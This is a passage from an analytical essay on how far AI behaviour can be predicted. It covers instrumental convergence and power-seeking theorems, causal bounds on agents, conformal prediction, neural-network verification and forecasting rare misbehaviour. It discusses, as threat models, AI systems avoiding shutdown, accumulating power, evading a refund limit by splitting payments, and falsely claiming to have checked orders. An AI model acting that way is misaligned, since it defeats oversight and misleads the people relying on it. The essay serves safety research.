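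Dennett did not require the beliefs to correspond to anything in particular inside the agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description may help someone predict what bears will do as the climate warms, whether or not anything in their brains corresponds to that belief.

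The manager of the appliance shop could take the same stance towards the email model. In two years of refund emails, it has behaved as if it wanted customers to get what the shop's policy allows, and also as if it wanted to write replies that sound like the shop's earlier ones. These two goals led to nearly the same replies about refunds, but may lead to different ones when a customer asks about a gas cooker. Deep Blue's programmers did not have this problem, because they had written its goal into the program.

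### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a short proof that no person can predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals. Suppose a person could accurately predict the system's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

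The proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that somebody can predict every decision, so it shows only that everybody will get at least one wrong. Somebody could still predict 999 decisions in every 1,000 without contradicting it. Some decisions are also easy to predict however clever the agent is. Arbital notes that an agent can become predictable in a very simple, closed domain where people already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence that wanted to avoid losing would block its opponent's row.

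The step from predicting decisions to being equally smart is also doubtful. Anyone with a copy of Deep Blue and a suitable computer could predict its moves by running the copy, and would be no better at chess afterwards. The person and the copy together do play as well as Deep Blue, as Yampolskiy could reply, but this does not produce a contradiction, because the definition only makes a superintelligence smarter than a person, not smarter than a person who has a copy of it. The proof does support the claim that people who could reliably work out a machine's best moves in their heads would not need the machine.

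Exact prediction isn't easy even when the agent is less intelligent than the forecaster. Yudkowsky points out that predicting an opponent's exact moves would require predicting their mistakes too. A grandmaster can't say in advance which blunder a beginner will make. This counts against Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb of estimating surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and its forecaster.

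Yampolskiy grants that people may still predict a superintelligence better than chance, and reviews several things they might predict. The physicist Michael Nielsen, for example, thought the laws of physics would let people rule out some possibilities. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, but this does not follow from the proof. To know that a system is safe, one needs to know that it will not do certain things, which is much less than knowing what it will do. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and tip the board over.

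Yampolskiy also points out that almost any goal can be reached in many ways, most of which have side effects that nobody wants. This is a bigger problem for predicting a system from its goal. The visitor in the car expects the friend to stop at red lights on the way to the airport, and that prediction comes from knowing what else the friend cares about. Deep Blue's programmers could predict a win without worrying about how it would win, because it could only make legal chess moves.

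### Goals that almost any agent would have

Even if nobody knows a system's final goal, it might be possible to predict some of its intermediate goals. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed in 2008 that sufficiently advanced systems with very different goals would share certain drives, such as acquiring resources and protecting themselves. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. A system can pursue most goals more effectively if it has money and is not switched off. If this is right, the prediction should hold in any domain and for nearly any goal.

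Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often conflated. The first is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The third, which is much stronger, is that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. In Thorstad's example, money would be useful for many of a philosopher's goals, but it doesn't follow that the philosopher would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because most people also care about other people and about the law.

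The best-known attempt to prove something of this kind is by Turner, Smith and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward, and moves from state to state. It always acts so as to get the highest possible total reward, with each later step counting for less by a factor *γ*. They define the power of a state *s* as

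$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, *γ*) is the best total the agent could get starting from *s* if its rewards were *R*. The average is over the rewards it might have, so power in this sense is the ability to do well under many different goals. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s*, and that reward doesn't reflect its ability to shape the future. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

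Suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room with two spots and stay at whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to being off and the two spots. In four of them, one of the spots gets the 3, so the agent's best choice is to stay on. With 99 spots and 100 different rewards, staying on would be best in 99% of the possible assignments.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for two actions that lead to separate sets of states, where the agent can reach each set only by taking the corresponding action at that point. If the futures open after the first action include a relabelled copy of all those open after the second, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first as favour the second. This holds for every *γ* from 0 up to but not including 1. An agent that is off has only one future, so the comparison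 usually favours staying on. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that when *γ* is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around.

Thorstad objects that an agent's behaviour depends on the rewards it actually has, not on how it would behave if they were shuffled. Shuffling the values of a person who would help an old woman across the road could produce someone who would rob her instead. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but it does not make the person more likely to commit one, because neither a person's upbringing nor an AI system's training sets values by shuffling them. Treating every shuffle as equally likely is the same mistake as weighting all rules equally in the no-free-lunch theorem.

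Thorstad also describes a variant of the world in which the single "off" state is replaced by Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the example with two spots, if eight linked states for counting sheep replaced "off", the highest of the ten rewards would fall in Dreamland in 80% of shuffles. The theorem would then imply that the agent tends to retire there to count sheep. Thorstad concludes that either the danger is very easy to remove, or a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like being off, and counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour. The second is more plausible, since the number of states depends largely on how somebody chose to model the world.

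One can argue for convergence without counting anything. An agent trying hard to book a flight cannot book it while switched off, so it has some reason to avoid being switched off. Whether it acts on this reason depends on how much weight it gives to booking the flight compared with its users' wishes. Thorstad is optimistic about such questions for language models, partly because GPT-4o, when asked, refused to give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. But this is weak evidence, because a model can explain what people would find acceptable without acting accordingly.

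Even if convergence is real, it would often do little to predict what a system does on an ordinary new task. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the core of the idea but notes that in many situations none of the options gives the agent more power than the others. For example, the shop's model gains no power by telling a customer to clean a burner rather than ring an engineer. The paper argues that the prediction becomes more useful if future agents get chances to acquire absolute or nearly absolute power.

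### Whether trained models maximise anything

All of this assumes that the system has a goal and chooses its actions to achieve it. Thorstad mentions doubts about this assumption, which the philosopher Adam Bales has examined, but does not pursue them. These doubts are serious for language models. Deep Blue compared positions using a scoring formula in its program. A language model's outputs are scored during training, but the finished model need not contain any score of its own or choose between actions by comparing their results.

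A goal is useful for predicting a system only if it is much simpler than a list of the system's past actions and still accounts for what the system does in many different situations. Any behaviour maximises something, because we can always invent a goal that gives 1 point to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else, but nobody can use that goal to predict what the system will do next. A chess program clearly has a useful goal, which is to win. A chatbot that is helpful in one conversation and obstructive in the next, after a small change in wording, may not have one.

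### What past behaviour reveals about beliefs

Even if a system maximises something and an observer knows what it is, the observer still has to know the system's beliefs to predict its behaviour. Suppose one bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and another as if it believed that short days do. The two would behave alike in cold winters but differently in a warm one, when the days are just as short. Bellot and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, worked out exactly how far an observer who has seen only a system's past behaviour can narrow down the system's choices in a changed environment.

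They assume that the system acts as if it had a world model, an internal representation of how its actions lead to outcomes. They represent this world model as a "structural causal model", which lists variables and gives a rule for how each depends on the others and on hidden factors. To work out the effect of forcing a variable to take a certain value, one replaces that variable's rule with the value and leaves the other rules alone.

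Their next assumption, "grounding", is that in the training environment, the world model assigns the true probability to every observable result of every decision *d*. The system then chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model. Utility, *Y*, lies between 0 and 1, and the observer can measure it. The observer also has unlimited data and knows what follows from every possible decision in training, including ones the system rarely takes.

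In the new environment, the system's preference for *d* over another decision *d*\* is the gap between the utilities it expects:

$$\Delta_{d>d^*}=\mathbb{E}_{\widehat M}[Y\mid do(\sigma,d),c]-\mathbb{E}_{\widehat M}[Y\mid do(\sigma,d^*),c]$$

Here *M̂* is the system's world model, *σ* is the change in the environment and *c* is what the system can see about the current case. Many world models may fit the training data, but if the gap is above zero in all of them, the system will not choose *d*\*. Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two possible decisions, the definitions are equivalent.

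### The medical case

Their main example is a system that chooses between two drugs, 0 and 1, where *Y* = 1 means the drug worked. A measure of blood pressure, *Z*, is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the system nor the observer can see which type a patient is. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take another medicine, which fixes *Z* at 1 for everybody. The table gives two world models, A and B, and shows whether each drug works for each type.

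| Patient type | *Z* in training | Training: drug 0 / drug 1 | Model A with *Z* forced to 1 | Model B with *Z* forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

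Both models match the training data perfectly, but a system with model A would give the new patients drug 1, while a system with model B would give them drug 0. No amount of further data from the old environment would show which model the system has. The system could also have the wrong model. If model A is correct and the system has model B, it will choose drug 0 expecting an 80% success rate and get 20%. Someone who predicted that the system would keep choosing well because it always had would be wrong about both the action and the outcome.

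But the training data does narrow things down. Patients of types 1 and 4 already had *Z* = 1, so forcing *Z* to 1 changes nothing for them, and the two models agree about them. The observer knows nothing about how the others would respond. At worst for drug 1, it fails for all of the others and drug 0 works for all of them. Writing *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>0</sub> for the probabilities observed in training under each drug, the success rate of drug 1 is then *P*<sub>1</sub>(*Z*=*z*, *Y*=1), and that of drug 0 is 1 − *P*<sub>0</sub>(*Z*=*z*, *Y*=0). Subtracting one from the other gives the bound:

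$$\Delta_{1>0}\ \ge\ P_1(Z{=}z,\,Y{=}1)+P_0(Z{=}z,\,Y{=}0)-1$$

Drug 1 worked for types 1 and 4, both of which had *Z* = 1, so the first term is 0.4. Drug 0 failed for only one type with *Z* = 1, so the second is 0.2. The lower bound is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, which equals the gap in model B. Swapping the drugs gives 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8, so the upper bound is 0.8. The system's preference for drug 1 over drug 0 therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Without data, it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. Since the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the observer can't rule out either drug.

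The bound is tight, meaning that some world model that fits the data reaches it, so no analysis of the same behaviour under the same assumptions could improve on it. This makes the result stronger than the general point about grue, that different rules can fit the same data, because the bound measures how much the data leaves open in a given case.

In this example, neither of the first two terms can be larger than the share of training patients who had *Z* = 1, so the bound can be above zero only if that share is more than half. Suppose instead that 90% of training patients had *Z* = 1, that 80% of all patients given drug 1 had *Z* = 1 and recovered, and that 70% of all patients given drug 0 had *Z* = 1 and did not recover. The bound is then 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, and the observer can be sure that the system will not choose drug 0. The system's behaviour is predictable here because the new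 environment is mostly like the old one.

Knowing more about causes can improve predictions more than a larger sample would. In the original example, suppose everyone knew that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, and the system's model reflected this. Training patients with *Z* = 1 would then be representative of everybody. Among them, drug 0 worked half the time and drug 1 always worked, so the gap would be 0.5 and the system would certainly choose drug 1. Bellot and colleagues analyse a weaker version of this assumption and show that it also tightens the bounds. Making the assumption requires good grounds, however, and it is false in both model A and model B.

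### More environments, vaguer changes and the wrong goal

Observing the system in more environments can help, provided its world model is accurate in each of them. Suppose the new patients will all be on a special diet and have *Z* fixed at 1. If 40% of training patients had *Z* = 1 and half of those ate that diet, only 20% of the training data matches the new situation. If diet does not affect blood pressure, a trial that put everybody on the diet would raise this to 40% and shrink the possible range of the gap from 1.6 to 1.2. In general, each environment gives its own valid lower bound, and the observer can use the highest. Bellot and colleagues prove that bounds from several environments are at least as informative as those from the original environment alone, but an extra environment may add nothing.

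In these examples the observer and the system both know what has changed. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that learns only that the causes of *Z* will be different in the new hospital, but not how. They prove that no amount of past behaviour then lets the observer rule out any decision. The table shows why. In the new hospital, perhaps only patients of type 5 have *Z* = 1. For those patients, a system with model A would expect drug 1 always to work and drug 0 never to work, while a system with model B would expect the reverse. The gap could therefore be anything from −1 to 1.

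Partial information about the change restores some of the lost predictability. If the hospital tells the system that 90% of the new patients have *Z* = 1, compared with 40% in training, the lower bounds for a patient with *Z* = 1 are about −0.55 and −1. These bounds are not tight, so the system might be somewhat more predictable than they imply.

The system might also have learned to pursue something slightly different from what the observer measures. Call this proxy *Y*\*, and suppose that whenever the drug works by the official measure, there is at least a 90% chance that it works by the system's own. In the case where *Z* is forced to 1, the lower bound for drug 1 over drug 0 becomes

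$$\Delta_{1>0}\ \ge\ 0.9\times P_1(Z{=}z,\,Y{=}1)-1=0.9\times0.4-1=-0.64$$

The bound in the other direction is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. With no known relation between the proxy and the official measure, both bounds fall to −1, and past behaviour is no guide. Even at 100% agreement, the first bound would be −0.6 rather than the original −0.4, because this kind of agreement only covers cases where the drug worked, and the system might still count some official failures as successes.

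Bellot and colleagues relax their other assumptions in similar ways. When they allowed the system's beliefs about the training environment to be off by up to 0.1 (measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event), a search through randomly sampled alternatives gave lower bounds of −0.55 and −0.88. If the system only notices differences in utility above some threshold, the observer can rule something out only when the gap exceeds that threshold. Each relaxation makes the system harder to predict, and predicting a real system would probably require several at once.

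Some beliefs cannot be inferred from a system's behaviour even in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer could tell if a system regards its own decisions as fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Nobody observes the same person as a member of both groups. If people in one group get an average utility of 0.7 from a decision, the system might believe that they would have got anything from 0 to 1 in the other, so the perceived difference lies between −0.7 and 0.3. Whatever the average, the range includes zero, so the observer can never show from behaviour alone that the system believes it is being unfair.

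These results apply to an idealised agent, and Bellot and colleagues list several ways real agents may differ. A system might not behave consistently enough to fit any single world model. It might follow rules, such as never taking a harmful action, regardless of expected utility. Their models also leave out feedback, where an effect influences its own cause, though feedback is common in conversations with customers. Real observers have limited data, which adds uncertainty that the bounds do not include.

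The bounds are also better suited to a distribution shift than to a new domain, because they compare two environments described by the same variables. If a courier strike made every parcel late, the shop's manager could put figures from the model's past handling of late parcels into the formula. But the refund emails contain nothing about yellow flames or the smell of gas. For a value of *Z* that never occurred in training, the first two terms of the bound are zero, which leaves −1.

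## Mathematical guarantees outside the test conditions

The bounds of Bellot and colleagues apply only to a system that acts on a world model and maximises something. Other bounds hold regardless of how the system works internally. Many of these start from a record of the system's errors in one setting, and they weaken or stop applying when people use the system in another.

### What a test result guarantees

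Suppose the shop's manager picked 3,000 refund emails at random, none of them from the training data, and found that the model got 4% wrong. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how misleading such a sample can be. The chance that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by *ε* or more is at most

$$e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

where *n* is the number of emails tested. With *n* = 3,000 and *ε* = 0.0224 this is just under 5%, so the manager can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 6.3%. The inequality needs no assumptions about the model, which could have a trillion parameters or toss a coin for each reply.

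The guarantee assumes that the tested emails and the later ones come independently from the same source. If a tenth of next month's emails are about broken cookers, the guarantee covers only the other nine tenths. The model might get every cooker email wrong, so the manager can conclude only that the overall error rate is below about 16%. If all the emails are about cookers, the test guarantees nothing. To conclude more, the manager needs an assumption about how the two kinds of email are related.

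### A bound for a second domain

The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns rules that give yes-or-no answers, such as a classifier that marks emails as urgent or not urgent. Let *H* be the family of rules that training could have produced, and *h* the one it did produce. Then

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h)\ \le\ \epsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d(\text{old},\text{new})+\lambda$$

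Here *ε* is the error rate in each domain. Any two rules in *H* disagree on some fraction of old emails and some fraction of new ones. The middle term, half the divergence *d*, is the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair of rules. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two domains that any single rule in *H* achieves.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of refund emails, half the divergence is 0.30, and the best single rule is wrong on 1% of each kind of email, so *λ* = 0.02. The classifier and the best rule can disagree on at most 6% of refund emails, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. On cooker emails they can disagree on at most 30 points more, or 36%. Whenever the classifier is wrong about a cooker email, either it disagrees with the best rule or the best rule is wrong too. Its error rate there is therefore at most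 36% + 1%, which matches the formula:

$$0.05+0.30+0.02=0.37$$

The true error rate could be far lower than 37%. A bound above 50% would be higher than the error rate the shop could get by tossing a coin.

The manager can estimate the divergence without knowing any right answers. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes the link between the divergence and a second classifier that predicts which domain an input came from. If this classifier can't do better than chance, the domains are close. For a new domain, the divergence is likely to be large, since almost any modern model can tell an email about a refund from one about a burner. A large neural network could also learn either of two rules that agree on every refund email and disagree on every cooker email, which makes half the divergence 1 and the bound useless. The bound is more informative for a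 small family of rules and a mild shift, such as customers writing shorter messages.

### The term that needs right answers

The manager cannot find *λ* from the emails alone. Suppose the classifier decides whether a customer is entitled to a refund, and the shop shortens its refund period. The emails stay the same, so the divergence is zero. But if the right answer changes for 20% of them, any rule will get each of those emails wrong under either the old policy or the new one. *λ* is then at least 0.20, and a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time under the old policy could be wrong 25% of the time under the new one.

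*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring this term usually requires some labelled data (cases with known right answers) from the new domain. A manager who has such data could test the classifier on it. By Hoeffding's inequality, 300 labelled cooker emails would give a 95% upper limit on the error rate about 7 percentage points above the observed rate, and the manager would not need to estimate a divergence. So the bound is more useful for explaining why transfer to a new domain succeeds or fails than for predicting whether it will succeed.

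The bound has also inspired a training method in which a network learns to represent emails in a way that hides which domain they came from. This shrinks the divergence, but it may also remove information that the classifier needs, and so increase *λ*. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment on images in which *λ* was much higher for a network trained this way than for a standard pre-trained one.

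### Conformal prediction

A forecaster can give a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, instead of limiting the error rate of single answers. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, does this for any model, accurate or not.

Suppose the shop now has 99 cooker emails for which an engineer later confirmed the fault, and has kept them out of training. For each email, the model gives a probability to every possible fault. The manager proceeds as follows:

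1. For each of the 99 emails, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the confirmed fault. This is the model's error on that email.
2. Rank the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new email, list every fault whose error would be no more than 0.85, which means every fault with a probability of at least 15%.

The list will contain the true fault at least 90% of the time, because the new email brings the total to 100 cases and its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A poor model still reaches 90%, but it produces long lists and sometimes lists every fault.

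The argument holds only if the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. It also guarantees only an average across all the emails. If 80% of the emails are about electric cookers and 20% about gas ones, the lists might contain the true fault for 98% of the electric cookers but only 58% of the gas ones, which averages 90% overall.

If gas cookers rise to 60% of emails, coverage falls to 74%. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues published a correction for this kind of shift in 2019. Each held-out gas email now counts three times, because gas emails are three times as common as before, and each electric one counts half. The manager adds the new email's own weight to the total and sets the threshold so that 90% of that total lies below it. Coverage returns to at least 90%, but the lists get longer. This works only if the manager knows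 the new proportions and the same descriptions still correspond to the same faults. It can't help with induction hobs if none of the 99 held-out emails was about one.

Even when the shift is unknown, the loss of coverage is limited. In the simplest case, all the held-out emails come from one source and the new one from another. Coverage then falls by no more than the total variation distance between the two sources, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. When gas cookers went from 20% to 60%, this distance was 0.4, so coverage without the correction had to be at least 50%, and it was 74%. Barber, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues proved a more general version in 2023, which also lets a forecaster give less weight to older cases. For a kind of appliance that never appeared before, the distance is 1, so there is no guarantee.

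Language models write free text, which has no fixed list of possible answers. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto split each answer into separate claims and delete those with confidence scores below a cut-off. They use held-out answers to set the cut-off so that, in a chosen share of answers, every remaining claim is correct. On factual questions and mathematics problems, they could guarantee this for 80–90% of answers while keeping most of the original text. The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble those used to set the cut-off, so it would not carry over from mathematics problems to questions about gas cookers.

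### Proving a property for every input in a box

Neural-network verification uses the network's parameters instead of a sample of its errors. Since the network is a known sequence of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, a program can sometimes prove that the network's output has a certain property for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tested.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, that should sound an alarm whenever its output is above 0.05. It computes

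$$a=\max(0,\,x-y),\qquad b=\max(0,\,x+y-0.8),\qquad \text{output}=a-b$$

An engineer wants to prove that the alarm sounds whenever *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* is between 0.1 and 0.3. These ranges form a box. Passing them through the first layer gives *a* between 0.1 and 0.5 and *b* between 0 and 0.1. The output is therefore at least 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, which is too low to prove that the alarm sounds. But *a* is smallest and *b* largest at different points in the box, so the output's true minimum is above 0.

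Splitting the box solves this problem. When *x* is between 0.4 and 0.5, *b* is always 0 and *a* is at least 0.1, so the output is at least 0.1. When *x* is between 0.5 and 0.6, *a* is at least 0.2 and *b* is at most 0.1, so the output is again at least 0.1. The alarm therefore sounds at all of the infinitely many points in the box. A larger network may need so many splits that the program runs out of time and returns "unknown". Given enough time, a suitable program can always settle the question for a fixed network built from steps like these, so Rice's theorem is not the obstacle here.

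### What verifiers can handle

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the networks.

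| Task | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a controlled system safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying images (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
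| Classifying images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the problems for VGG-16, the largest network, range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every input value. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are much harder to verify than other networks of the same size. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, but the organisers marked ten of its results on other networks as incorrect. The winner also had one result marked incorrect. Verifiers are programs and can have bugs, so the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

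Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One of the competition's networks, trained to give provable results, correctly classifies 57% of the images in a standard test, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. A verifier could prove for only 35% of the images that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 8/255 of its range.

No entry covers a model comparable to a modern chatbot. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, about 1,400 times fewer than GPT-3. It tried to confirm that the model's choice of next token stays the same under any change of up to 0.002 in the numbers that represent the prompt, and succeeded for 20 of the 50 samples. The method doubles its error estimate because a smaller multiplier led to some false confirmations, so even these results are weaker than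 proofs.

### Why a box is not a domain

Most of the image problems concern a small box around one picture. The transformer problems, for example, allow each of 3,072 colour values to move by up to 1/255 of its range. It would take about 10<sup>6473</sup> such boxes to cover every possible picture. Real pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, but nobody can describe them precisely enough to list the boxes that would cover them. The property also depends on a person having labelled the picture in the middle of the box. Proving that the answer stays the same within the box is useful only if that answer is right, and in a new domain nobody has checked it.

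One set of problems allows more natural changes. Its boxes contain settings for a second network that slants handwritten digits, so each proof covers every slanted version those settings can produce. The winner proved 64 of these properties and refuted 8. But such proofs cover only the kind of change somebody built into the second network.

With language, it is also unclear what the box contains. The sentence classifier in the table takes as input 30 numbers that summarise a sentence, and each box is just large enough to hold several paraphrases of one sentence. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be something no customer could write. Other paraphrases may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

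A box can cover the whole domain, though, if the system is small enough. In the control problems in the table's first row, the two to six inputs describe every state the system can be in, within fixed limits. The verifier checks that if the network certifies a state as safe, the state satisfies the safety constraints and the next state is certified too. If both hold for every state within the limits, a system that starts in a certified state stays safe for ever. The proof needs both the network and a mathematical description of how the system moves.

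### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this approach to far more capable systems. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world around it
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

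The world model here is something for people to inspect and criticise, separate from whatever representation the AI system has inside it.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is not enough for dangerous systems. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But this estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports the reply to Arvan that knowing how something works can justify confidence that inspections alone cannot.

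But engineers had a good theory of loads and steel, and it is hard to see where the world model for advice on gas cookers would come from. It would have to cover how customers read instructions, what they leave out of their emails, and what state their kitchens are in. The specification would also need to define harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm and causation are both hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once or defining harm separately for each context. They also want the world model to be conservative where possible, meaning it should allow for more effects than could really happen. This protects against surprises but can also rule out useful actions. For example, no advice about burners is provably safe if the model allows that a customer might do anything after reading it.

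A more modest version avoids most of these problems by limiting what a system can do instead of predicting what it will decide. The shop could let the model choose only between four messages written by a gas engineer, such as "turn off the gas and ring the emergency line" or "let the burner cool, then clean the cap". A short program, like the judge that Melo and colleagues propose, would block everything else. The shop could then prove, without knowing anything about the model, that no customer will receive any other message.

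The model could still tell somebody with a gas leak to clean the cap. The software could send the emergency message whenever an email contains the word "gas", but that guarantee would not cover a customer who writes only that the kitchen smells of rotten eggs. The restriction also removes most of the reason for using a general-purpose system. An agent that can write its own emails and run its own programs also has a short list of permitted actions, but running a program can have almost any effect. Limits on actions therefore work well when the harmful actions are easy to name, as with refunds above £500, but poorly when the harm depends on what the system writes.

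### Cheap proofs about software

Proofs about the software around a model now take much less work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude sometimes had to repair bugs before the properties held. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs that use a library for RISC-V chips can't crash from a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

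An AI model that makes mistakes can write proofs without having to be trusted. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that a small program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, and the model then tries again. In February 2026, Theorem's *lf-lean* reported that AI models had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another, completing 97% of the translations on their own. The project took about two person-days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

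In each case, a correct result could be defined exactly. A memory error has a precise definition, and Theorem's software could use the original text to generate the requirements for each translation. "Gives good advice about cookers" has no such definition, and a faster prover would not help to write one. Engineers could verify the code that runs a language model, but this would show only that the computer does the model's arithmetic correctly. The model's behaviour comes from its parameters, and proofs about those would require knowledge of the model's internals that researchers mostly lack.

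Cheap proofs make limits on actions more reliable. The shop could now afford to prove that its payment software rejects every refund above £500, including requests in foreign currencies or with malformed numbers. The manager would still have to think of everything the rule should cover. If the rule applies only to single payments, the model can send two £300 refunds for the same order. And if an employee can make payments by hand, the model could ask the employee to send the money, which no proof about the payment software would prevent.

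## Estimating how often a deployed model will misbehave

A limit on actions covers only the harms that somebody thought to name. Developers have to estimate from safety tests how often a model will go wrong in other ways. These tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send language models billions every day.

If the shop's model falsely claims to have checked an order once in a million replies, a test of 10,000 emails will almost certainly miss it. That rate would hardly matter to the shop, but a service that answered a billion queries a day would send a thousand false claims daily.

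### Measuring near misses

A test in which a model never misbehaves can still help estimate how often it will misbehave once deployed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, does this by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the behaviour. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it might reply honestly to the same email 9,999 times and make a false claim once. That email's elicitation probability is about 0.0001. Another email that also got an honest reply in the test might have a probability of one in a billion.

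The more emails the shop receives, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this maximum often grows regularly enough to extrapolate if one converts each probability *p* to a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Probabilities of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.5 have scores of −2.22, −1.93 and 0.37. The score can rise without limit while *p* stays below 1, so extending a line through the scores never gives an impossible probability. Extending a line through log *p* could give a probability above 1. If the highest probability were 0.0001 among 100 emails and 0.001 among 1,000, that line would give 1 for a million emails and 10 for ten million.

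With 1,000 test queries, the method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every query and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. The highest belongs to the 1-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest to the 1-in-100 query.
3. Plot the logarithm of these fractions against the scores and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a rarer query, such as the 1-in-100,000 one, read off its score and convert it back to a probability.

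Let *S*(*ψ*) be the fraction of queries that score above *ψ*. The fitted line is

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

where *a* is negative, because higher scores are rarer. For the 1-in-*n* query, *S* is 1/*n*, so the left-hand side is −log *n*. Solving for the score and converting back gives

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The paper prints the first of these with a minus sign in front of *b*, which is a slip.

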